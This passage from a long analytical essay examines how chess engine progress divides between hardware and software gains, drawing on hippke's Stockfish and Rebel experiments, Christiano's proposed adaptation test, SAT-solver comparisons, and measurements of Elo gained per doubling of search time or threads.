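The two values differ because of self-play inflation. A gap of 631 points gives Stockfish 13 an expected score of 97% against Stockfish 3, and a gap of 379 gives it 90%. Two versions of an engine share most of their code and judge most positions alike, so in many games only the few improvements separate them. An unrelated opponent makes different mistakes, and an improvement that reliably beats the old version may not matter against it. The developers add to the inflation by adopting a change after it has beaten the previous version,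 which favours changes that work well against that opponent.

Self-play also inflates the measured gain from hardware when a fast copy of an engine plays a slow copy. hippke's 189 points came from games between versions of Stockfish, so it is fairer to compare them with the developers' 631 points than with CCRL's 379.

A more serious mistake is that both percentages leave the hardware gain out of the total. CCRL and the Stockfish developers tested the two versions on equivalent hardware, so the gains of 379 and 631 points came from software alone. If the new processor helped both versions equally, it would add 189 points to each figure. The total gain would then be 568 points by CCRL's measure, with 33% from hardware, and 820 points by the developers' measure, with 23% from hardware.

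The 32-fold result allows another estimate that doesn't need a rating list. The new software was worth five doublings of computing (a factor of 32), and the new processor supplied three (a factor of eight), or 38% of the eight in total. On a correct reading of the experiment, software's share was between about 62% and 77%, which is more than hippke claimed.

All these games lasted 30 seconds or less. hippke strongly assumed that longer games would give the same result but had not tried them.

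### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

For a comparison across 25 years, hippke first chose Fritz, but versions from before 2001 don't work with current testing software. hippke instead used Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, which its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted to work with that software. Stockfish won all 1,000 games of a first run, which showed only that the gap was very large. hippke then ran more games on a rented server, giving each engine one processor thread, 128 MB of memory, and 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds a move. Stockfish 13 won 1,893 of these 1,911 games and drew the other 18, all with Rebel playing White.

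hippke's estimate of the gap was 941 points, with a margin of 63. The formula gives nearly the same answer. Rebel scored 9 points out of 1,911, so

D = 400 × log10(1,902 / 9) = 930

The result depends entirely on those 18 draws, and chance alone could have put it anywhere between about 850 and 1,020 points.

Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 on CCRL's list, so hippke gave Rebel a rating of 3630 − 941 = 2689 on the modern machine. In 1996, Rebel was rated 2415 on SSDF's list, running on a 90 MHz Pentium. Faster hardware had added 274 of the 1215 points between Rebel's 1996 rating and Stockfish 13's. The often-quoted split of 23% for hardware and 77% for software comes from this calculation.

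The calculation combines ratings from two lists, 25 years apart. Between 1996 and 2014, Rebel 6's rating on the same Pentium fell from 2415 to 2306 on SSDF's list. Most of that drop probably came from a change of scale, since SSDF once lowered all its ratings by 100 points because the top ones looked unrealistic compared with human ratings. The lower figure is better to use with CCRL's ratings, because CCRL set its scale by SSDF's in 2006. Using it raises hardware's share to 29%.

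The rating formula matters even more. The logistic formula and the normal curve that Elo originally used give similar results for ordinary gaps, but they diverge when one side wins almost every game. On the normal curve, a score of 0.47% corresponds to a gap of only about 734 points.

| Calculation | Gap between the engines | Gain from hardware | Hardware share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As hippke published it | 941 | 274 of 1,215 | 23% |
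| Gap recomputed from the score | 930 | 285 of 1,215 | 23% |
| Rebel's 2014 rating from SSDF | 941 | 383 of 1,324 | 29% |
| Elo's normal curve | 734 | 481 of 1,215 | 40% |
| Normal curve and 2014 rating | 734 | 590 of 1,324 | 45% |

Engine rating lists use the logistic formula, so the first three rows are more consistent with the other ratings in the calculation. But nobody knows which curve is right for rating gaps this large. A tester could avoid the problem by measuring the gap in several smaller steps, using engines of intermediate strength.

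The time controls probably bias the result as well. SSDF's games allow three minutes a move, while hippke's allowed about 2.1 seconds, so Rebel had a much faster processor but about 86 times less time to use it. hippke still credited Rebel with 200 times as much computing as on the Pentium, assuming it had searched 90,000 nodes a move on the older machine. Over three minutes, that is only 500 nodes a second, far below the 6,200 that Stockfish 8 searched on a slower Pentium.

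If Rebel was about as fast as Stockfish 8, it searched over a million nodes a move in SSDF's games. The rented server ran at 1.5 million nodes a second on each thread, or about three million a move. On these figures, Rebel had roughly three times as much computing as before, and most of the new machine's extra speed was used to play faster games. A test at three minutes a move would have helped Rebel more than Stockfish, because the gain from extra time shrinks as the search grows. The 23% is therefore best treated as a low estimate of hardware's share, though software's share is more than half even at the highest figure in the table.

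### Matches with unequal computing

Some testers have made the same point by giving the older program far more computing power. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) describes a match he arranged after hearing a grandmaster and another strong player claim that engines had improved in the past decade only because computers had. (This is Albert Silver, an editor at the chess software company ChessBase, not David Silver of the AlphaGo papers.) He ran Komodo 8 on a smartphone and Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a desktop computer with four cores. By his measurement, Komodo ran 50 times slower on the phone than it would have on the desktop.

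Komodo won four games and drew two. A 5–1 score corresponds to a gap of 280 points, but six games are too few to establish the size of the gap. Silver played only six because he had to enter every move by hand. ChessBase also sells Komodo, and the article ends with a recommendation to buy it. The CCRL ratings he quotes are better evidence for his claim. They put Komodo 8 at 3232 points on a single core and Shredder 9 at 2725, a software gain of 507 points in about ten years.

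A reader commenting on the article suggested running both engines on the same computer and giving the newer one a fiftieth of the time. Roman Zhukov later used this method with a much larger time handicap. In *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020), a thread on the TalkChess forum, he reports a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine of 2005, and a version of Stockfish from April 2020, a few months before Stockfish adopted neural evaluation. Fruit had 140 minutes a game plus 40 seconds a move, while Stockfish had about a thousandth as much, 8 seconds plus 0.04 seconds a move. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11.

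That is a score of 70.5%, or a lead of 151 points. With 100 games, the true lead could be from about 100 to 210 points, so Stockfish was clearly stronger even at these odds. Fruit searched an average of 275 million nodes a move and Stockfish 187,000, a ratio of nearly 1,500 to one. The match took about five days on a home computer that ran two or three games at a time.

It is still one amateur's test of one pair of engines, posted on a forum without the checking that a rating list gets. But its result agrees well with hippke's experiments. Zhukov put Fruit's rating at somewhat over 2800, so Stockfish was playing at about 2950 or a little better. hippke's measurements give Stockfish 8 a rating of roughly 3000 for the same number of nodes. A 33 MHz 386 from 1989 could search almost that many nodes in three minutes, since it ran Stockfish 8 at 1,000 nodes a second.

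The 1000:1 result has since become a standard argument among chess programmers. In *The future of computer chess* (2025), another TalkChess thread, a participant called syzygy says that Stockfish crushed Fruit at those odds. That overstates the result, since Stockfish drew or lost 48 of the 100 games. He also estimates that the speed of a single core rose less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020. If that is right, better software was worth over a hundred times as much speed as the improvement in a single core.

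### Memory and processor instructions

Others in the same thread objected that much of this software progress was really hardware progress. Christopher Whittington argued that large memories and very high speeds make new kinds of program possible, so engines improved in ways no programmer could have managed on an older computer. He proposed a match in which Stockfish had only 64 KB of memory for its tables. He expected Stockfish to win, but thought hardware had made most of the progress possible. Thorsten Czub went further, saying that an improvement that doesn't fit into the memory of an early-1990s chess computer may not be software progress at all.

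syzygy answered that by this standard there had been no software progress since 1948, because programmers in the 1980s already had far better hardware than Turing. He also noted that he had owned a computer with 2 GB of memory in 2005, and that a quarter of that would have been plenty for Stockfish.

Zhukov's settings support him, since Stockfish had only 8 MB for its transposition table while Fruit had 256 MB. hippke also judged that the size of this table changes Stockfish's strength by only a few points. Whittington's objection is stronger for the computers of the 1980s, which had a few kilobytes of memory and no fast way to multiply, but it doesn't explain why engines improved so much after 2005.

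Readers of Silver's article noticed a related problem. An engine from 2006 can't use processor instructions that chip makers added later, so it gains less from a new processor than an engine written for that processor. SSDF's list gives only a rough idea of the size of this effect. Moving to the Q6600 added 84 points to Shredder 8's rating and 126 to Shredder 12's, but the 42-point difference is within its margin of error.

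Tests that run an old engine on a new machine, like the matches with Rebel and Fruit, probably understate what hardware contributed, because the old engine was not written for the new chips. When hippke estimated how Stockfish 8 would play on old machines, the new engine had that handicap, yet it still came out about ten years ahead of the PC engines of the time. If newer programs do well on both kinds of machine, unfamiliar hardware can't be the main reason for their success.

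syzygy did concede that hardware had helped in a different way. Faster computers let programmers test each change over many quick games, and the internet let them share what they found. Stockfish's developers test their changes in this way, so part of the gain that these experiments credit to software came from computing power that the developers used between releases.

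## The view that no single hardware share exists

The estimates so far divide progress between hardware and software. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that it has three sources: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He made the argument in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a post offering prizes for an experiment.

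The use of many processor cores is an example of the third. A reader of the post noted that Stockfish's lead over other modern engines grows when many cores are available, because its developers have worked on how the cores share a transposition table. That work would have added nothing on a home computer of 1995, which had a single core. Because this software improvement helps only on newer hardware, anyone who splits progress between hardware and software has to decide which share it belongs to.

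Christiano wanted to separate the three because he was interested in how quickly software improves when people put more effort into it. If engines improved mainly because programmers kept adjusting them to faster machines, extra programmers would achieve less once the machines stopped getting faster.

### Slowing one engine and speeding up the other

His experiment pits an old engine against a new one, each among the best of its time, in two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on a machine from its own period, and the tester slows the new engine until the two are equal. In the second, the new engine runs on a modern machine, and the tester speeds up the old engine until it catches up. Each match gives the factor by which the tester had to change one engine's computing power to make the two equal.

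Christiano gives the example of a new engine that needs only 1% of the old hardware to match the old engine, a factor of 100, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one. The first factor measures improvement at the level of play for which programmers wrote the old engine. The second also includes adaptation to modern machines, which would be worth another factor of 100 here. If both factors were 100, there would be no sign of adaptation.

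The first match may understate how well people could program an old machine, because hardly anyone still tries. hippke believes nobody tunes Stockfish for searches much shorter than a few million nodes a move. In *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, Lejeune (2020) put a recent four-core processor at about 2,000 times the speed of a 66 MHz 486. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine Komodo, replied that Stockfish would probably be quite weak in fast games on the older chip because of how it prunes its search. A participant in another TalkChess thread, *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, says Komodo is stronger than Stockfish at search depths below about ten plies. Christiano's rules allow for this by letting the tester use whichever modern engine plays best on a very small computer.

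The rules also call for the tester to match the old machine's memory. Measurements in *Useful data*, a collection of test results on Stockfish, suggest that memory matters less than one might expect. In games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move, cutting Stockfish 15.1's transposition table from 64 MB to 8 MB lowered its rating by about 11 Elo points, and cutting it to 1 MB lowered it by 48. Small tables reduced the rating more in longer games because a longer search fills them up. An old machine visits far fewer positions, so a smaller table is enough.

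### The partial results

hippke's tests of Stockfish 3 and Rebel 6 supply some of the numbers. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13. In the other direction, hippke let Stockfish 3 search 10 million nodes a move and found that Stockfish 13 needed only 375,000 to play equally well. hippke called this a factor of 30, though the exact ratio is 27.

The second factor comes from only ten games, so its similarity to the first is weak evidence that eight years of work on Stockfish involved almost no adaptation. Even if half the games are draws, a level score over ten games is compatible with a true gap of up to about 160 Elo points in either direction. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from three doublings of its computing, or 63 per doubling, so an error of 160 points corresponds to a factor of about six in computing. The second factor could therefore be anywhere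 from 5 to 180.

Both tests also used short searches. Games in the first lasted 30 seconds or less, and in the second, Stockfish 3 searched only as many positions as a good 2013 processor could visit in one second. If two engines are equal at a certain pair of speeds, describing the new engine as slowed down is equivalent to describing the old one as sped up. Two matches can therefore reveal adaptation only if they are played at very different levels of play, and these two probably weren't.

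hippke also found that Rebel 6, searching 16 million nodes a move, played about as well as Stockfish 13 searching 20,000. That is a factor of 800 in computing. On hippke's laptop, Rebel took 21 seconds a move and Stockfish about a fortieth of a second. But this is a single factor, and it corresponds to neither of Christiano's matches. Rebel was searching at least ten times as many nodes as it probably could on a Pentium in three minutes, and Stockfish was searching far fewer than it would on a modern machine.

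A rough calculation suggests that Rebel would need a much larger increase in computing to match Stockfish 13 at full speed. When the two had equal time, hippke put Stockfish's lead at 941 points. If each doubling of computing added 70 points, a common rule of thumb, Rebel would need between 13 and 14 doublings, or about 11,000 times as much computing. If the gap is instead 734 points, as calculated from Elo's normal curve, it would need about 1,400 times as much. Both figures are probably too low because the gain per doubling shrinks as the search grows.

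Christiano later described a comparison closer to his design, based on hippke's graphs of Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, and Stockfish 8. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. In the other direction, Christiano concluded that old programs basically can't reach modern strength by running on more hardware. The two factors therefore differ enormously, which suggests a large role for adaptation. Christiano said that he or hippke should publish a summary, but neither appears to have done so. No one else seems to have published the full experiment either, with matched memory and enough games in both directions.

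### Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17

The best measurements of how software's advantage changes with speed cover only three years, but they rest on far more games. *Useful data* reports matches in which Stockfish 17, from 2024, had a fixed amount of time and Stockfish 14, from 2021, had up to eight times as much. Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move in the short games, and six times that in the longer ones. Each row below comes from about 36,000 pairs of games at each speed.

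| Time for Stockfish 14 | Stockfish 17's lead, short games | Stockfish 17's lead, longer games |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times as much | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times as much | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times as much | −18 | 46 |

Stockfish 14 needs six to seven times as much computing to match its opponent in the short games. In the longer games, eight times as much is not enough, and *Useful data* extrapolates that it would need 16 times as much.

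Whether these results show adaptation depends on whether the software gain is measured in Elo or in computing. With equal time, Stockfish 17's Elo lead was almost identical at both speeds. Measured in computing, the new software was worth more than twice as much in the longer games, because extra time helped Stockfish 14 less there.

All of these games began from lopsided openings. With more ordinary openings, the lead at equal time fell from 108 points in short games to 72 in longer ones, but the factor still rose from about five to more than eight.

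Better pruning is one reason a program's computing advantage can grow with the length of the search. A small saving at each ply compounds, so a method that hardly matters in a short search can matter a great deal in a long one. To look 20 plies ahead from the starting position, Stockfish 10 visits about 7 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17. It visits 21 times as many at 30 plies and 338 times as many at 49. Each figure comes from a single search, and 49 plies in one version are not necessarily as good as 49 plies in another.

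### Why the order of division matters

hippke's comparison of Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 supplies three of the four ratings needed for a full division of progress. Stockfish 13 on a 90 MHz Pentium is missing.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives Stockfish 8's ratings with short searches, which can be used to estimate its rating on the Pentium. If the Pentium allowed 90,000 nodes a move, as hippke assumed for Rebel, Stockfish 8 would be rated about 2,900. Scaling up from Stockfish 8's speed on a 75 MHz Pentium instead gives about 1.3 million nodes in three minutes, and a rating of about 3,200.

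| | Pentium 90 | Modern machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish | 2,900 to 3,200 | 3630 |

The total gain is 3630 − 2415 = 1,215 points. If the program changes first, while the machine is still a Pentium, software accounts for 485 to 785 points and hardware for the rest. If the machine changes first, Rebel gains 274 points from it, and software accounts for the remaining 941.

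| Order | Software share | Hardware share |
|---|---|---|
| Program changes first | 40% to 65% | 35% to 60% |
| Machine changes first | 77% | 23% |
| Average of the two | 59% to 71% | 29% to 41% |

The new machine adds 274 Elo points to Rebel, the old program, but 430 to 730 to Stockfish, the new one. The extra 156 to 456 points appear only when the new program runs on the new machine, so they count entirely toward whichever factor, hardware or software, changes second.

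The last row of the table uses the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing the earnings of a joint venture. It takes what each partner adds when joining and averages this over every possible order of joining. With two partners, each gets half of whatever they could produce only together. The method treats both partners alike, and the shares always add up to 100%. But splitting the joint gain equally between hardware and software is a convention that nothing about the engines requires.

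These percentages only illustrate the arithmetic. They combine ratings from different lists, and Stockfish 8 stands in for a later version with neural evaluation that might not run on a Pentium. The value of 3,200 fits better with Rebel's 2415, since both refer to about three minutes a move. The normal curve would also raise Rebel's rating on the modern machine to 2896 and cut software's share to 60% when the machine changes first. If both the normal curve and the value of 3,200 are used, software's share would be 65% in one order and 60% in the other. The chess data are too uncertain to show how much the order matters.

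### A complete set of four results

One experiment in another field produced all four results. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a long list of logical conditions. They ran three old solvers (1996 to 2003) and three new ones (2016 to 2019) on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with 900 seconds for each. The table shows how many problems the best solver in each group completed.

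| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 | 93 |
| Best new solver | 106 | 195 |

The total gain is 122 problems. Software accounts for 33 of them (27%) if the program changes first and 102 (84%) if the machine changes first, for an average of 55%. More than half the gain, 69 problems, comes only from changing both, so the order matters more here than in the chess example.

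Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware, because new solvers on the old computer beat old solvers on the new one by 106 to 93. They add that the two effects can't be separated entirely, since programmers exploit new processor features and the requirements of modern algorithms can guide the design of new processors.

Results for individual solvers show adaptation more directly. Grasp, from 1996, completed 73 problems on the 1999 computer and only 76 on the one from 2019. Siege, from 2003, completed 37 on the old computer and 93 on the new one. In this test, which solver was better depended on the computer.

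The experiment has two limitations. The new solvers solved nearly all of the 200 problems on the 2019 computer, so the gain might have been larger on a harder set. The "best old solver" is also a different program on each machine.

### The span of years

hippke drew a similar conclusion about time. Having credited hardware with about 50% of the progress over roughly ten years and about 22% over 25, hippke wrote that a fixed percentage is not a good answer. If each doubling of computing adds fewer points than the last while software keeps adding points at a steady rate, hardware's share must fall as the period gets longer.

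A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose that computing power grows exponentially with time t, that the rating points it adds depend on the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, and that software adds one unit a year. Leaving out the constants, the rating is

ln(t) + t

where the first term comes from hardware and the second from software. From t = 1 to t = 2, hardware adds 0.69 and software adds 1, so hardware's share is 41%. From t = 1 to t = 5, it is 1.61 out of 5.61, or 29%. But from t = 5 to t = 10, hardware adds 0.69 and software adds 5, which makes the share 12%, even though the period is only slightly longer. The starting date matters as well as the length.

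hippke's own percentages are poor evidence for the decline. After the corrections to both calculations, hardware's share is 23% to 33% over the shorter period and 23% to 45% over the longer one, so it no longer clearly falls as the span grows.

By SSDF's ratings, hardware accounted for 71% to 85% of progress in the 1990s and 28% to 46% in the 2000s. This is better evidence that hardware's share depends on the dates measured. Someone who measured across both decades could get almost any figure in between by moving the start and end dates.

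### Comparing computing at equal strength

Christiano's method avoids some of these problems by measuring how much computing each engine needs to reach a fixed level of play, rather than dividing Elo points. Stockfish 13 played about as well as Rebel 6 with one eight-hundredth of the nodes. This result doesn't depend on which curve converts scores into ratings, on linking rating lists from different decades, or on whether someone counts hardware or software first.

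The hardware share depends on the level of play. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimates that modern algorithms saved at most two to three orders of magnitude in computing, and finds that the advantage shrinks on computers as old as the 386. No program can do much on a very slow machine. A claim that better software is worth a factor of 50 or 800 in computing is therefore incomplete without the level of play it applies to.

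Counting doublings instead of Elo also changes hardware's share. The software factor of 800 is 9.6 doublings. Stockfish 8 ran about 11,500 times as fast on a 16-core AMD processor from 2021 as on the 75 MHz Pentium, which is 13.5 doublings, so hardware supplied 58% of the total. Comparing one thread of hippke's server with a 90 MHz Pentium instead reduces the hardware speedup to about 200 times, or 7.6 doublings, and hardware's share to 44%. Measuring in Elo, hippke attributed 23% of the gain to hardware for the same pair of engines.

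Christiano's comparison of Fritz and Stockfish 8 gives opposite answers about whether hardware or software mattered more, depending on the level of play. Modern software would have cut the spending on computing needed to win the 1995 championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by far more than 1,000, so hardware looks several times more important at that level. Software looks much more important for reaching the level of 2015, because the old program couldn't get there on any realistic machine. Christiano accepts both answers and says the relevant one depends on the question.

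Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found the same dependence in language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The team includes Neil Thompson, whose regressions credit computing power with most of the progress in chess. They compared the transformer, the design behind current models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less training compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for text-prediction accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They conclude that progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and zero against another. Their experiments used small models, and they extrapolated to large ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls this kind of progress scale-dependent and leaves measuring it to future work.

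*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up their computing and had little reason to look for other kinds. Chess programmers were in a similar position, since their users and tournaments kept moving to faster machines. A modern engine saves only a factor of 50 in computing at the 1995 level of play, perhaps partly because programmers have not spent the last thirty years writing engines for 1995 hardware.

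## How fast the gain from each hardware doubling shrinks

Much of the dispute over hardware's share is about how many Elo points an engine gains when its computing power doubles. If home computers double in speed every two years, they double 13 times in 26 years. The top rating on SSDF's list rose by about 1,300 points over a period of that length. Hardware would account for 910 of those points (about 70%) if each doubling added 70 points, and 260 (about 20%) if each added 20.

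Thompson and colleagues' regression has the same gain at every level of play, 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling. Most experiments on single engines show the gain shrinking as the search grows, but estimates of how quickly vary. The units also differ. Early experimenters measured points per ply, later ones measured points per doubling of thinking time, and some doubled the number of processors, which usually adds less than doubling the time.

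### Points per ply

In Ken Thompson's matches between versions of Belle, each version played 20 games against the one that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, a gap of 241 Elo points, and the four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version, a gap of 168. According to Grace, the gain slowed above seven plies, and Monroe Newborn found a similar slowdown when he extended the experiment to greater depths.

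Levy and Newborn estimated that searching one ply deeper takes six times as much work, or 2.58 doublings. At that rate, a gain of 200 points per ply is equivalent to 77 points per doubling. Newborn's own rule was 100 points per doubling, which fitted Belle's results at depths of four to six plies, but deeper versions gained less than it predicted.

Thompson recalled in 2005 that he had expected the curve to level off eventually but couldn't tell where, because Belle was still on the steep part. He roughly estimated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Deep Blue was searching about 13 plies when it beat Kasparov.

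In the discussion under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the writer Gwern Branwen doubts that the early flattening was real and suspects that Thompson mistook an ordinary logarithmic or power-law curve for one that was levelling off. Thompson had little computing power for the experiment and apparently never returned to the question with faster machines.

The small number of games supports this doubt, since a score of 16 out of 20 is consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 90 to 640 points. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) reviewed the published experiments and concluded that none had enough games per match to show whether the gain was shrinking. The last column of this table converts his figures from gain per ply to gain per doubling, assuming that each extra ply takes six times the work.

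| Year | Program | Depths in plies | Games per match | Reported gain | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3 to 8 | 20 | 246 per ply | 95 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4 to 9 | 20 | 217 per ply | 84 |
| 1988 | TechMate | | 32 or more | 156 per doubling | 156 |
| 1990 | HiTech | 4 to 9 | 16 | 195 per ply | 75 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 4 to 9 | 16 | 232 per ply | 90 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | | 50 | 109 per doubling | 109 |
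| 1996 | Phoenix | 3 to 9 | 20 | 228 per ply | 88 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3 to 9 | 80 | about 200 per ply | 77 |

Lotech, a version of HiTech with less chess knowledge, gained more than HiTech from each extra ply. That would make sense if search can make up for missing knowledge, but 16 games per match are too few to establish the difference. Zugzwang's gains did not shrink over nine doublings, and The Turk's gains grew with search depth.

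### Heinz's matches with Fritz

Heinz estimated that a convincing test would need at least 1,000 games per match. He ran seven matches, 14,650 games in all, between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6 whose search depths differed by one ply. He had already checked the openings by playing 2,500 games between identical copies, in which White scored 51.4%.

| Depths in plies | Deeper copy won | Draws | Deeper copy lost | Wins per loss | Elo gain |
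|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 4.2 | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 5.6 | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 4.4 | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 4.0 | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 4.1 | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 3.8 | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 3.0 | 84 |

The gain from each extra ply halved between the seventh ply and the twelfth. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that it had shrunk, but not by how much. Haworth, in *Self-Play*, recalculated the statistics and found the evidence stronger than Heinz had claimed, because Heinz's formula treats two draws as a win and a loss. This overstates the standard error by about a quarter in the shallowest match and by half in the deepest.

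Elo gains per ply have since become hard to interpret, because pruning has changed how much computation a ply requires. In the TalkChess thread *Computer Chess Strength*, one participant says an extra ply adds about 50 points in modern engines but often takes less than twice the time. Comparing engines from different periods therefore requires a measure based on computing power.

### From a few thousand nodes to millions

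hippke's experiment with Stockfish 8 covers twelve doublings. It starts from a CCRL rating of 3302, which the engine had earned with 22.5 seconds a move on an old Athlon, or about 17.5 million nodes. hippke's computer needed only 2.24 seconds to search that many, so a 40-move game took each side 90 seconds. hippke then had this version play a copy with 45 seconds and kept halving the time. The matches had 100 games each at first and 1,000 in the second half of the experiment.

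hippke later added results from a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013. The two engines' node counts differ slightly, so the ranges in this table are approximate.

| Nodes per move | Gain for Stockfish 8 | Gain for Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | | 303 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 335 | 280 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 201 | 237 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 277 | 208 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 86 | 179 |
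| 64,000 to 128,000 | 175 | 156 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 53 | 136 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 67 | 134 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 108 | 115 |
| 1 to 2 million | 35 | 93 |
| 2 to 4 million | 28 | 79 |
| 4 to 9 million | 20 | |
| 9 to 17 million | 14 | |

Stockfish 8 lost a total of only 205 Elo points over the first five halvings from 17.5 million nodes, but 1,074 over the last five, which ended at 4,300 nodes. Its gains from individual doublings vary too erratically to be precise, but Houdini's shrink almost smoothly with each doubling.

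These curves help explain why hardware's share was higher in the 1990s than in the 2000s. In three minutes, Stockfish 8 can search about 180,000 nodes on a 386 from 1989, about 1.1 million on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 23 million on a Pentium III from 1999. On Houdini's curve, a doubling added over 130 Elo points at the 386's speed and fewer than 79 at the Pentium III's.

Developers don't tune their engines for very short searches, which may explain part of the steep rise there. Houdini and Stockfish differ most between 1 and 4 million nodes, where Houdini gains about three times as much per doubling.

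### Conflicting results in longer games

Larger tests give much higher gains at the top of the range than hippke found. *Useful data* describes a 1,000-game match between two copies of Stockfish, one with 8 minutes plus 4.8 seconds a move and the other with an eighth of that. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. If Stockfish searched one or two million nodes a second, this match covered roughly the same range as hippke's last three doublings, which added only 62 points in total.

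Chance can't account for the whole difference. A 100-game match has a margin of error of about 26 points even if 85% of the games are draws, and the sum of the results from three such matches has a margin of about 46. The choice of openings is a more likely cause. The sample command hippke gives for running the matches doesn't select any openings. If hippke used it as written, every game began from the standard starting position, where two copies of a strong engine mostly draw. The Stockfish testers used a set of prepared openings.

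Tests of small speed changes agree better with the larger match. In *Useful data*, making Stockfish 16% faster added 32 Elo points in games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, and 21 points in games six times as long. That is 151 and 97 points per doubling of speed. In 2023 the developers tested Stockfish without the quick updates to its neural network. This reduced the engine's speed by 46% and lowered its rating by 68 points in the longer games, or 76 points per doubling.

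The thread *Doubling of time control* contains the longest series, from matches between copies of Komodo. Eight successive doublings, starting from 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo points. In the last match, one copy had about 43 minutes plus 25.6 seconds a move, and the other had half as much.

Self-play inflates all these figures. Even so, a modern engine with a few seconds a move can realistically gain 70 Elo points per doubling against a copy of itself from varied openings. When nearly every game is a draw, a gain of 20 or less is more typical.

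The gain also depends on the engine. *Useful data* reports a tournament in which each release from Stockfish 7 to Stockfish 15 played both at 5 seconds plus 0.05 seconds a move and with 20% more time. In games from lopsided openings, the extra time added 38 points to Stockfish 7 and 25 to Stockfish 15, equivalent to 145 and 93 points per doubling. Applying the gain measured on a current engine to an old one will therefore tend to underestimate how much the old one gained from faster hardware.

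### Extra processors

Doubling the number of processors adds less playing strength than doubling the speed of one. Alpha-beta search uses the result for one move to skip work on the next. If two processors examine the two moves at once, the second can't use the first's result, so it searches positions that a single processor would have skipped. In current versions of Stockfish, all the threads (streams of work, usually one per processor core) search the same position and share results through the transposition table, but they still duplicate some work.

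fastgm, in *Stockfish 8*, measured the loss by giving one thread twice as much time as two threads. After 3,000 games, the single thread was 6 points ahead. When it had four times as much time as four threads, it was 18 points ahead. Kai Laskos compared these leads with the points that Komodo had gained from extra time. He calculated that two threads were as good as a processor 1.91 times as fast, and four threads as good as one 3.52 times as fast.

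Another participant noticed that both results fit Amdahl's law, a formula for computations in which only part of the work can be shared:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here n is the number of processors and p is the part of the work they can share. With p at 95.5%, the formula gives a speedup of 13.4 for 32 threads and a limit of about 22 for any number of threads. This was too pessimistic for later versions of Stockfish. *Useful data* finds that 64 threads need about twice as many nodes as one thread to play equally well, so they play about as well as one thread on a processor 32 times as fast. The loss shrinks as games get longer.

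The gain also depends on how the engine divides work among processors. In *Lazy SMP and "lazy cluster" experiments*, Daniel Shawul reports that a second processor made his engine reach a fixed depth 1.73 times as fast with one method and only 1.11 times as fast with another. Laskos argues that playing games is the only proper way to measure the benefit for engines like Stockfish, presumably because their extra threads also improve the search in ways the nominal depth doesn't reflect.

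fastgm, in *Elo gain by core doubling*, ran the same kind of experiment up to 128 threads, with 3,000 games in each match and 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move.

| Threads | Gain for Komodo 14 | Gain for Stockfish 11 | Stockfish draws | Stockfish wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 78 | 91 | 59% | 4.3 |
| 4 against 2 | 74 | 81 | 63% | 4.1 |
| 8 against 4 | 59 | 66 | 68% | 3.8 |
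| 16 against 8 | 43 | 49 | 72% | 3.1 |
| 32 against 16 | 25 | 46 | 74% | 3.0 |
| 64 against 32 | 33 | 47 | 76% | 3.5 |
| 128 against 64 | 4 | 14 | 80% | 1.5 |

The last doubling came from running two threads on each of the computer's 64 cores, which made Stockfish only about 50% faster. Too little memory may have held back some of the other large configurations. fastgm kept the transposition table at 128 MB throughout, but the Stockfish FAQ recommends 16 MB per thread in games of this length, or 1,024 MB for 64 threads. Stockfish 11 also had a setting that made it avoid draws, and one participant thought this might have increased its gains relative to Komodo's.

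### Doublings in Go

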